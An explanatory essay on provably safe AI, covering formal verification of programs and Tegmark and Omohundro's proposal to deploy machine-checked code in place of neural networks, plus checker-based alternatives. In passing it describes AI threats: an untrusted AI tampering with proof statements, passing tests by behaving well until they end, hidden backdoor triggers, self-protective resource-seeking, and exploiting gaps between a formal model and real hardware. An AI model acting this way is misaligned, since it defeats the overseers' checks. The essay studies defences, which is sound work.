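# Provably safe AI: using neural networks to discover algorithms and deploying verified software instead

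## Programs, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety based on mathematical proof. Physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose a version in which people use the most powerful neural networks to discover new algorithms but never deploy the networks themselves. They instead deploy ordinary software that implements those algorithms and comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a human-written specification. Nearly every part of this idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science much older than today's AI, in which practitioners prove that a program meets its specification in every case.

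Someone wrote each line of a conventional program, usually for a reason, and a patient reader can follow an input from the first line to the last. A neural network also has written code, but it is short and mostly repeats two steps, multiplying the input by large tables of numbers and applying a simple function. The numbers in those tables determine how the network behaves. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody wrote them. A training procedure started from random values and repeatedly adjusted them to make the outputs score better. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number and still not know why it gives one answer rather than another.

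A neural network is a well-defined mathematical function, so in principle we can prove things about it. But a proof about a program relies on the structure its author gave it, and a network's billions of trained parameters have no obvious structure of this kind.

### The sorting example

A program that sorts a list of whole numbers turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Before anyone can prove the program correct, someone has to write a formal specification, which defines what "correct" means. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes the specification as the intent of the program in a formal language: the types of its inputs and outputs, plus conditions that they must satisfy.

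A first attempt at a specification is "the output is in order". If the output is the list b₁, …, bₘ, this means that bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1.

This specification is badly wrong, though it looks right. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets it, since an empty list has no neighbours that could be out of order. A valid proof that the program meets the specification would take only a few lines.

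A second condition fixes this by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring exactly as often in both. If the condition required only that both lists contain the same numbers, the input 3, 3, 1 could produce the output 1, 3. Under the two conditions together, each input has exactly one correct output, and the empty list is correct only when the input is empty.

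Even in serious projects, a program can meet its specification and still be useless. A compiler, for example, translates code into processor instructions. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy notes that a compiler that reports an error on every input counts as verified under his definition, "although useless". He deliberately leaves this problem to ordinary testing. His proof covers the more dangerous failure, in which a compiler silently produces wrong code.

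Many different programs would meet the specification. A simple one inserts each number into its proper place, as a card player does with each new card. Its main part, *insert*, takes a number x and a list that is already in order. If the list is empty, the result is x alone. If x is no greater than the first number, x goes in front. Otherwise the first number stays where it is and *insert* places x in the rest of the list. To sort a list, the program sorts everything after the first number and then inserts the first number into the result.

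The proof has to cover every list, of any length. Most of it shows that *insert* keeps an ordered list in order. Here is one step of that part in words.

Suppose the list starts with y, the rest of it is M, and x is greater than y. Then *insert* returns y followed by the result of inserting x into M. Since M is shorter than the full list, the proof can assume by mathematical induction that *insert* handles M correctly, so the result of inserting x into M is in order and contains only x and the numbers in M. The original list was in order, so y is no greater than anything in M. It is also less than x, so it is no greater than anything that follows it, and the whole result is in order.

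A proof checker takes this argument in a formal language, where each step cites the rule or earlier line that justifies it, and tests whether every step follows. It does this by matching symbols, so it needs no information about what sorting is for. If the author forgot the case where x equals y, the checker reports a gap.

### What testing leaves open

A tester would run the program on some lists and check the results. Even for lists of exactly ten numbers, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2³²⁰ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so the tester can only try a sample. Bursuc and colleagues write that test cases can typically show that a program has bugs but not that it has none. One of their examples is Shellshock, a security flaw in the Bash command shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

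The seL4 project counted the defects that verification found after earlier use of the code had missed them. seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system, which runs with full access to the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misread specifications and updates missed in one place, though many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Student projects are less thorough than industrial testing, so the ratio probably overstates the advantage of proof somewhat. Still, the team also found a surprising number of plain typos in an earlier model of the kernel that they considered relatively well tested.

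### Finding a proof and checking one

Someone had to think of the argument about y and M. For a large program, the hard part is finding the right intermediate claims, above all the invariants, which are statements that every operation must leave true. The seL4 proof needed more than 150 invariants, and establishing them took 80% of the effort in the first and larger of its two stages. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, so people, or now AI systems, have to search for a proof.

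Checking a proof requires no such invention and takes far less work. More than 750 people have built Mathlib, the mathematics library for Lean (a language for writing both programs and proofs), and it now contains over 270,000 theorems. Mathlib is the largest test on the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers for Lean. In late November 2026, the official checker verified all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes of processor time, and the fastest competitor took 63 seconds.

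The gap matters most when no human could read the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, found with AI's help and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean had run it through the checker and declared "full confidence". One press report is not enough support for a claim this large, but the division of labour it describes, in which AI helps find a proof and a separate program checks it, is ordinary.

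Engineers exploit the same asymmetry on a small scale. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, has to decide which variables share the processor's few fast storage slots, which amounts to colouring a graph so that no two linked nodes get the same colour. The usual heuristic is difficult to prove correct, so CompCert runs it unproved and then uses a simple checker, which Leroy proved correct, to test whether the colouring is legal. If it is not, compilation stops, so a bug in the heuristic can prevent a program from compiling but cannot put an illegal colouring into the finished program.

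### The trusted base

A proof means only as much as the things it rests on. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For CompCert, Leroy lists the following:

- the mathematical descriptions of the C subset that CompCert accepts and of the processor's instructions
- the parts nobody had verified yet, such as the parser and the linker
- the tools that turned his verified text into a compiler one can run
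- the proof assistant itself

He worries least about the proof assistant. He finds the first item the most delicate, because no proof can establish that a mathematical description of C matches the C standards and programmers' understanding of the language.

The seL4 team originally assumed that the C compiler, the assembly and boot code, and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the kernel's binary code follows the meaning of the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The proof still depends on correct hardware and a correct specification. Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's complaint that such a proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification, but they reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. Specifications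 of real systems do contain errors, and these can be subtle.

The proof checker can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for machine-language programs whose entire trusted code, including the logic and the safety condition, is less than 2,700 lines. Lean checks proofs in a small component called the kernel. The automation that helps people find proofs is outside the kernel and doesn't have to be correct, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

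But a kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which would let a false theorem through. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that tests are a weak defence against soundness bugs because these bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. A second kernel, written by another author in another language, is unlikely to contain the same bug. If one kernel accepts a proof and the other rejects it, at least one of them has a bug, and the disputed proof helps locate it.

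This is why Lean's kernel has many implementations. The official one is in C++, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes an independent one in Rust. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the arena in February 2026. By late November, the arena had 36, in languages including Haskell, Java and COBOL.

The 36 checkers provide less protection than one might expect from their number, because some are variants of one another and a few accept some of the 97 invalid proofs in the arena's test suite. The official kernel, nanoda and the kernel from *Lean4Lean* reject all 97, but the *Lean4Lean* kernel derives directly from the C++ code and likely shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

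A proof from a hostile author requires extra precautions, because it could tamper with how Lean reads the theorem statement. The Lean manual counts "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases, for which it tells users to write the statement themselves in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and replays it outside the sandbox with the kernel, an external checker or both.

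### Dafny, Verus, Lean and Rocq

Two of the four tools that come up often in this field are Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus, which does a similar job for Rust programs. The programmer writes the conditions next to the code, such as the two conditions on the sorting function's output. The tool then generates logical formulas that, if true, guarantee the conditions hold, and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to determine automatically whether they are true. The solver proves most of them without help. When it can't prove one, the programmer adds hints, such as a loop invariant.

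In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq, the system Leroy used), the user builds the proof explicitly with commands called tactics, such as "use induction on the list" or "split into cases". The tool assembles the result into a complete proof, which the kernel checks. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, works in broadly the same style.

Solvers save a great deal of labour but have drawbacks. Leonardo de Moura wrote Z3, one of the leading solvers, before he started Lean in 2013. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit he co-founded, said that the solver's proofs were too brittle for whole programs because minor edits to the code broke them. It also called Dafny's trusted base "vast". The organization develops a rival to Dafny, so its criticism should be discounted somewhat. Still, the point about trust seems fair, because a Dafny user has to trust the solver and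 the translation into its formulas, whereas a Lean proof is checked by a small kernel. The two styles are also converging, as Lean now has a tactic called grind that works much like a solver but still produces proofs for the kernel to check.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee used the fact that proofs are easy to check to solve a different problem, how to run untrusted code safely. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the method to programs that run inside an operating-system kernel. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described it in general form.

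1. The user of the code publishes a safety policy, for example which memory locations a program may read.
2. The producer compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof.
3. The user's machine computes, from the code that actually arrived, a formula whose truth guarantees obedience to the policy. It then checks that the attached proof establishes this formula.
4. The program runs, as often as the user likes, without further safety checks.

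If an attacker alters the code, it either fails the check or still obeys the policy. Necula contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which show only who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes. The check does not depend on the producer's identity or motives, so the producer could be an AI system that nobody trusts.

The guarantee covers only the properties that the policy specifies. The policy in Necula's worked example covers types and memory, so a sorting program that always returned the empty list could pass a similar policy with a valid proof.

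### What a proof cost before AI

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, and its proof has 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, of which 11 were spent on seL4 itself and most of the rest on reusable tools and libraries. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years and says the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and excludes the boot code.

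Changes to verified software require more proof work, and the amount depends on what they affect. One new system call took a day to design and implement and less than a week to verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and re-verification took about a person-year. For software that changes every week, re-verification may be a bigger obstacle than the initial verification.

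CompCert took less effort. Leroy reports roughly 3 person-years of work and 42,000 lines of Coq. Only 14% of those lines are the compiler's own algorithms and 76% are the correctness proof, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. Two years later, *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reported that the project had grown to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years.

These are small programs. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a program of a million lines correct would take about 2,300 person-years, and probably more, because adding an invariant can force the people writing the proof to revisit code throughout the program. Bursuc and colleagues say this labour is why only a tiny fraction of software has been formally verified.

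## The proposal: learn with neural networks, deploy verified software

Verifying most of the world's software by hand would be too expensive. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect AI to take over most of the labour, and their proposal depends on it. A powerful neural network, the learner, works out how to do a task. People write a formal specification of what the finished software must and must not do. AI then writes ordinary code together with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small proof checker tests the proof. If the proof passes, people deploy the code instead of the learner.

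Most AI safety work tries to train networks to behave as people prefer. Tegmark and Omohundro call this valuable but inadequate, especially since anyone can misuse openly available models. They want a method that works even if the network is hostile and far more intelligent than its makers. Such a network could write bad code, but not a valid proof that the code meets a good specification.

### Where the idea came from

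Tegmark's half of the idea is to extract knowledge from neural networks. In July 2018 he gave a talk, "Intelligible Intelligence," at an AI conference in Stockholm. According to an attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he argued that AI will be easier to steer if people understand how it works. He also suggested that neural networks succeed, even though they can represent few of the possible mathematical functions, because the laws of nature belong to a tiny and rather simple subset of those functions. If he is right, that would help with extraction, which means rewriting what a network has learned as explicit code, because a simple function may have a short program.

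The notes do not mention verified code, but a grant from the same month does. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence* describes a two-year project in which Tegmark was to develop an algorithm that turns neural networks into the simplest possible conventional code, which people could read or verification tools could analyse. The worry then was hidden bias in systems such as those that compute "risk scores" for offenders, but by 2022 it had become superintelligence. In an interview that year, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Tegmark described first training a black box and then moving its knowledge into a safer system.

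Omohundro instead asked what one could prove about an AI system. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list properties such as using only specified resources, shutting down reliably under specified conditions and limiting self-improvement to specified types. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), he argued that these limits matter because approximately rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate, whatever their goals. He proposed building provably safe but limited systems first and using them to develop more powerful ones, with high confidence in safety at each stage. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), an excerpt from the paper, adds that one can in principle impose such limits on a system regardless of its goals.

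Omohundro did not propose replacing neural networks, and in 2013 there was little reason to. By 2023 the leading AI systems were neural networks, and nobody could prove much about them. Tegmark's approach of extracting learned algorithms from the networks provided a kind of software for which Omohundro's proofs might be possible.

### Three steps and four tasks

Tegmark and Omohundro set out a path in three steps:

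1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to implement them as proof-carrying code.
3. Establish a worldwide standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof, under specifications as strict as the risk demands.

They expect that the powerful programs people deploy will "generally not be neural networks", a view they call controversial. Their reason is that the inside of a language model looks far too messy to verify. They also extend proof-carrying code well beyond Necula's policies on types and memory, and expect it to eventually cover requirements such as never lying and never inventing a bioweapon.

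In a review, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), the blogger Peter McCluskey pointed out that the first step, training a new network, means running an unproven network on powerful hardware, which the third step seems to forbid. He saw one possible solution, which was to prove that nothing about the network can leave the training run except through the process that proves it safe. He didn't know how to do this, but he wouldn't bet against a much later AI managing it.

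Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks, and the proposal assigns only one of them to people:

| Task | Who does it | How Tegmark and Omohundro saw it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the algorithm or knowledge | AI | AI already beats people at many tasks, such as translation, but the knowledge is locked in the network |
| Write the specification | People, with AI looking for omissions | They want this to stay with people |
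| Write the code | AI | One of the two really hard tasks |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI | The other really hard task |

Tegmark and Omohundro allow AI to write the code and the proof, but people must write the program that checks whether the proof is valid.

Many readers thought the table put the difficulty in the wrong place. In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, Johannes C. Mayer grants that we can specify a chess program, because logic can describe everything in chess, but asks how a specification could even refer to a human being. Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated this objection and suggest starting with properties that are easy to state and still useful. Their examples include a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, a blockchain from which nobody can steal, and private messaging that does not leak.

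For the third task they describe two routes. In one, a language model writes the code directly, much as a physicist who has developed a feel for falling objects writes down the law of gravity. In the other, a second AI with full access to the learner's parameters works out what algorithm they implement and rewrites it as code. This is an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. In a December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) gave a toy example in which a small network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool turned it into Python, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly.

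### What changed by 2025

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk under the same title published two years later, presents a narrower and more confident proposal.

The goal of the 2023 paper was to control AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds), and it described people deploying an AGI made of proof-carrying code. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark spoke instead of "controllable tool AI", which answers or computes on request and doesn't pursue goals of its own. He argued that such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including a cure for cancer. He did not mention the secure hardware or the worldwide standard, which take up much of the paper.

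The preferred route has changed too. In 2025 Tegmark no longer mentioned a second AI that studies the first. He expected the learner to analyse its own knowledge and export it by vericoding, in which an AI writes both the code and the proof from a formal specification. One reason for his optimism was that people, alone among species, can turn their own know-how into explicit rules. In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro had worried about this route because of the same observation. They feared that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could do what people do, by which time, according to some researchers, it would be too late.

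Tegmark also reported that the success rate for proving existing code, an easier task than vericoding, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. For vericoding, he cited a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues in which language models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In 2023, the nearest equivalents were success rates at proving mathematical theorems. Self-export remains a goal. In *Neural network interpretability*, from September 2026, Tegmark (2026) still called it the "ultimate interpretability challenge".

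### Networks for learning, programs for running

The case for splitting the work this way starts with why neural networks succeed. Training uses a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Because the network is differentiable, one calculation gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter were raised slightly. The training procedure then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

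Ordinary programs have no such slope. Changing one character of a Python program usually makes it crash or do something unrelated, so a bad program is little help in finding a good one. A blind search would have to go through about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ strings of 100 printable characters one by one.

But the slopes matter only during training. After that, Tegmark and Omohundro argue, a network is just one way to organize many parallel calculations, and conventional software can use the same chips equally well. They therefore expect verified software that replicates a network's abilities to perform as well as the network, and sometimes better. For example, older methods interpolate functions of a few variables better than networks do.

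This argument seems to show that running a program doesn't require a neural network, but not that what the network learned has a form anyone can verify. An equivalent program certainly exists, because the network is itself a program that multiplies by those large tables. The proposal needs an equivalent program with structure that a proof can use, and differentiability has no bearing on whether there is one. Addition has a short program, but the shortest adequate description of how to recognize a face might be millions of numbers.

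In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts. Developers could then move the facts into a database and prove things only about the small remainder, the algorithms. This would make verification much easier if facts and algorithms can be separated cleanly. A commenter on McCluskey's review doubted that they can, suspecting that intuitive reasoning may have no simpler representation than a mass of weights linking concepts. McCluskey was pessimistic about proofs for anything more powerful than GPT-4, though he said this was only intuition, and he still thought the benefits justified trying.

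### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

If a superintelligent learner writes a million lines of code and a longer proof, no person can read either. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. One checker for Metamath, a very simple language for mathematical proofs, is about 300 lines of Python.

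McCluskey had summarized the proposal as starting with trustworthy AIs that search for proofs. Omohundro corrected him in the comments on the review, saying that the scheme needs no trustworthy AI because anybody can write a proof and anybody can check it. McCluskey accepted this but said he expected to need AI to generate the right specifications. His point stands, because the check catches bad proofs but not bad specifications, as the sorting program that returns an empty list shows.

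The 300-line figure is also a little misleading, since it leaves out the rest of the trusted base. The 2002 checker for machine-language programs, at just under 2,700 lines, is a fairer comparison. People can still read that much code, so the argument still holds.

### Splitting the search

Someone still has to find the proof. A proof can be written as a string of bits, and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a good intermediate goal can greatly shorten the search.

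Suppose the shortest proof of some claim is 40 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. A blind search may have to try 2⁴⁰ strings, about 1.1 trillion. Now suppose someone suggests a lemma that splits the proof in half, so that 20 bits prove the lemma and another 20 derive the claim from it. The two searches together cover at most 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ strings, about 2.1 million. That is about 500,000 times fewer, and the factor grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

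This saving depends on someone suggesting the lemma. If the searcher has to guess it from 2¹⁹ equally plausible candidates and runs both searches for each, the total is 2⁴⁰ again. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that good guesses are available. Good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and they divide large programs into small functions that people can verify separately. AI can learn to propose such divisions and reuse a growing library of functions with proofs attached. They cite progress in making good guesses in pure mathematics, where OpenAI's system proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and Meta's proved 82.6% two years later.

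The experience with seL4 supports them only in part, because a program is easier to divide into parts than the argument that it is correct. The seL4 proof does split into many lemmas, but its invariants span the whole kernel, which is why re-verifying a small change to the code could take so much work.

### Cats, rockets and the extractable fraction

The proposal would be of little use if a neural network could export only a small part of what it knows. Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that one can extract grows with its intelligence. He notes that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know in Python. If he is right, a network close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing what it knows and turning it into provably safe code. The proposal would then get easier to carry out as AI gets more dangerous, whereas most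 safety methods get harder.

A comparison between cats and people is weak evidence because the two differ in more than intelligence, most obviously in language. Among people, skill often doesn't come with the ability to explain it. For example, a champion may be a poor coach. Current language models are a better test than either comparison, since they have language and come in many sizes.

A growing extractable fraction might also be the wrong goal. Suppose 300 of one network's 1,000 skills can be extracted, and 5,000 of its successor's 10,000. The extractable fraction has risen from 30% to 50%, but the number of skills available only by running the network has risen from 700 to 5,000, and a company deciding whether to deploy the network will care about those 5,000.

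Tegmark's last argument is an analogy. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. In the 2022 interview, Tegmark told a similar story about Galileo, who as a boy could catch an apple using the neural network in his head and as an adult wrote down that thrown objects follow a parabola. The equation is more useful than the boy's skill because others can check it and engineers can program it into a spacecraft.

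Rockets suit the proposal very well because physicists have a compact and accurate theory of how they move. Many other jobs still depend on having the expert present. Hospitals employ surgeons instead of running software based on their knowledge, because nobody, including the surgeon, can write that knowledge down. The analogy is persuasive wherever a compact theory exists for the learner to find, but how much valuable work meets that condition is an empirical question.

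### Is it the only path?

The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Omohundro had held a similar view for years. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) wrote that any rigorously correct argument that a system is safe is a mathematical proof, and he saw no other path. The 2023 paper supports its claim with Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, not his famous incompleteness theorem.

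In logic, a model of some axioms is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. By the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. It follows that a statement without a proof is false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

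For a finite machine, one can confirm without Gödel that a safety property forbidding certain states always has either a proof or a violation. One starts with a list of the states in which the machine can start, then repeatedly adds every state that some input can lead to from a state already on the list. This ends because there are only finitely many states. If the finished list contains a forbidden state, the inputs that led there are a violation. Otherwise the list is a proof, because anyone can check that it includes the starting states, that no input leads out of it and that nothing on it is forbidden.

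Finiteness is essential here, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) explains. First-order logic, to which the completeness theorem applies, cannot uniquely describe the ordinary whole numbers, because any axioms for arithmetic written in it also have unintended models. For an idealized computer with unlimited memory, a safety property might therefore lack a proof only because it fails in one of these models, which corresponds to nothing a real machine could do. A stronger logic can uniquely describe the numbers, but it has no complete proof system.

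Real machines are finite, so this is not a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro. Three other things weaken their conclusion more.

The guarantee applies to a description of the machine, and the real machine may differ from that description. Omohundro himself had been making this point since his 2011 slides. In 2013 he warned that a system motivated to break its constraints would look for situations where the description is inaccurate. He gave the example of two virtual machines, simulated computers that are supposed to be isolated from each other, running on the same physical computer. Researchers showed that one could extract the other's secret key from traces in the processor's instruction cache. A proof that neither could read the other's memory might have been valid, and the key would still have leaked. The description can also allow behaviour that the real machine never shows, which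 can leave a property unprovable even though nobody can violate it on the real machine.

In the same text, Omohundro wrote that people can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray may flip a bit of memory. The 2023 paper sometimes goes further and describes violations as "provably physically impossible", although it lists as an open problem how to bound the error in treating a physical object as a computation. McCluskey reasonably complained of mixed messages about how much certainty the paper aims for.

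A proof can also exist but be too long to write out or too hard to find. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. That number has 2,467 digits, so nobody can write out the list of states described above. In practice people use invariants, such as "this list is in order", which cover an enormous number of states in one line. But the completeness theorem puts no limit on the length of the shortest proof. When a search fails, the property may be false, the proof may be very long, or the searcher may have been unlucky. McCluskey made much the same objection. It seemed reasonable to him to infer "unsafe" from "no proof" only with unlimited computing power and a specification of exactly the right properties. If the specification includes more than people need, the lack of a proof is little evidence of danger.

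Finally, an adversary has to find the violation, and intelligence does not always help. If a lock opens for a single random 256-bit key, nobody can prove that only the owner can open it, because somebody might guess the key. But if an attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong, finding the key takes about 2²⁵⁵ tries on average, or 6 × 10⁷⁶, however intelligent the attacker is. Cryptographers settle for weaker statements, typically that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success if certain mathematical problems are hard. Tegmark and Omohundro would probably accept such a statement, since they admire cryptography and want similar proofs that bound the probability of a bad outcome. Even so, a system can be safe enough when the strict property has no proof.

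Complete certainty about a machine, as described, does require a proof, but that is a much weaker claim than "the only path". Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument that does not need Gödel. They write that an intelligent adversary could manipulate every other ground for confidence. An AI can pass a safety test by behaving well until the test is over, but no amount of cunning gets an invalid proof past a correct checker. This is a strong reason to prefer proofs where one can get them, though it doesn't show that one can get them for everything that matters. In the body of the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro are more careful than in the subtitle, and write that their approach is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk.

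### Rice's theorem

One objection from theoretical computer science would rule out the proposal from the start if it were correct. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. "Never does anything harmful" looks like such a property.

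To see why the theorem holds, suppose an engineer had a tool that could determine whether any given program would ever print the word LAUNCH. She could take any program P and write a second program that silently runs P and then prints LAUNCH if P finishes. She could then use the tool on the second program to determine whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

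*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes from Rice's theorem that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. This is correct for a single verifier that has to handle every program, but false for particular programs. Sorting correctly is also a property of what a program computes, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. But the insertion program has a proof that covers every list of any length.

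Tegmark and Omohundro need AI to write one program for each job, together with its proof. The AI can choose a program that is easy to prove correct, so they don't need a way to judge arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this case in detail. It first proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard. It then gets around this limit by combining a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property into an infinite family of systems that are all guaranteed to have it.

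Some properties of individual programs no longer hold when the programs are combined. If neither of two programs writes outside its own memory, running one after the other won't cause such a write, but two programs that each send at most 100 messages may send 200 together. Someone has to prove that the operations used to combine programs preserve the property, and for interesting properties that proof may take most of the effort.

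Fox (2024) disputes a premise of the objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He argues, against a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, that traits such as being contained or moral do not in general meet the conditions of Rice's theorem, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has them. The proposal would work even if Fox were wrong.

Rice's theorem does limit this approach. A gate that admits only programs with proofs will reject some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them. This is tolerable for conventional software because the author can rewrite the program in a form that is easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend developing code and proof together largely for this reason. Nobody can rewrite a trained network this way without first extracting what it has learned.

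The problem of arbitrary programs also returns if the deployed software writes and runs new programs, because its proof then has to cover whatever it might write. The natural remedy is to make each new program carry a proof as well. Omohundro's 2011 slides already contain the requirement that no computation a program starts may violate the properties proved about the program itself.

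## Two opposing views that keep neural networks in use

Tegmark and Omohundro would remove the neural network from the finished product. Other supporters of formal verification would keep it, but for different reasons. Some think a separate checker can make a network safe by blocking every action that lacks a safety guarantee. Others doubt that proofs can cover most of what makes AI dangerous, so they treat verification as one safeguard among several and think capable networks themselves must also be made safer.

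### A checker between the network and the world

Seventeen researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro among them, wrote the fullest account of the checker approach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets its safety specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it fails to. Three components produce it, and the researchers rank the options for each from weakest to strongest:

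| Component | Its job | Weakest option | Strongest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describe mathematically what follows in the world from each output of the AI | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | State which effects are acceptable | No specification | Everything people might want, in every context |
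| Verifier | Show how far the AI meets the specification, given the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The main attraction is that nobody has to understand the network's billions of parameters, because the verifier can check each output separately. Developers could therefore keep the abilities of the best networks and still have a guarantee.

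Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide the same confidence as proof. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A dishonest developer can also hide a trigger in a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect. The researchers compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They also expect political benefits, since outsiders can debate a written specification, and rival countries could check each other's proofs without much trust between them.

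### Checking a car's next move

A toy braking rule in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) shows how such a check could work. A neural network drives a car that is catching up with another. The world model includes the gap between the cars, *p*, the speed at which the gap is closing, *v*, and the rate at which the rear car can brake, *B*. It assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed. The safety specification is that *p* always stays above zero.

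A car that brakes at rate *B* needs a distance of *v*²/2*B* to stop gaining on the car in front. So the gate lets an action through only if the gap will still be larger than *v*²/2*B* when the action ends. Otherwise the gate overrides the network and brakes.

Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the gap is 60 metres and it is closing at 20 metres per second. Braking would use 20²/10 = 40 metres of the gap. The network proposes to hold the car's speed for half a second. That would shrink the gap to 50 metres, which is still more than 40, so the gate allows it. Half a second later the network proposes the same again, but this would shrink the gap to 40 metres, which is not more than 40, so the gate brakes instead. When the cars reach the same speed, they are 10 metres apart.

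The proof that this always works uses the margin *p* − *v*²/2*B*, which is the gap minus the braking distance. The gate allows only actions that leave the margin positive. Braking doesn't change the margin, because the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate. If the margin starts positive, it therefore stays positive, and so does the gap. The proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses actions, so it would hold even if the network were trained to cause a crash.

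But it does mention the front car, whose driver may brake. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate where feasible, which means allowing for more behaviour than will occur. For people, whom nobody can model accurately, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring a proof that covers them all. The more behaviour a model allows for, the more cautiously the car has to drive. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the front car at 10, and either may brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 40 metres if the front car keeps its speed. If the front car may brake, the gap grows to 80 metres, because the rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car only 10.

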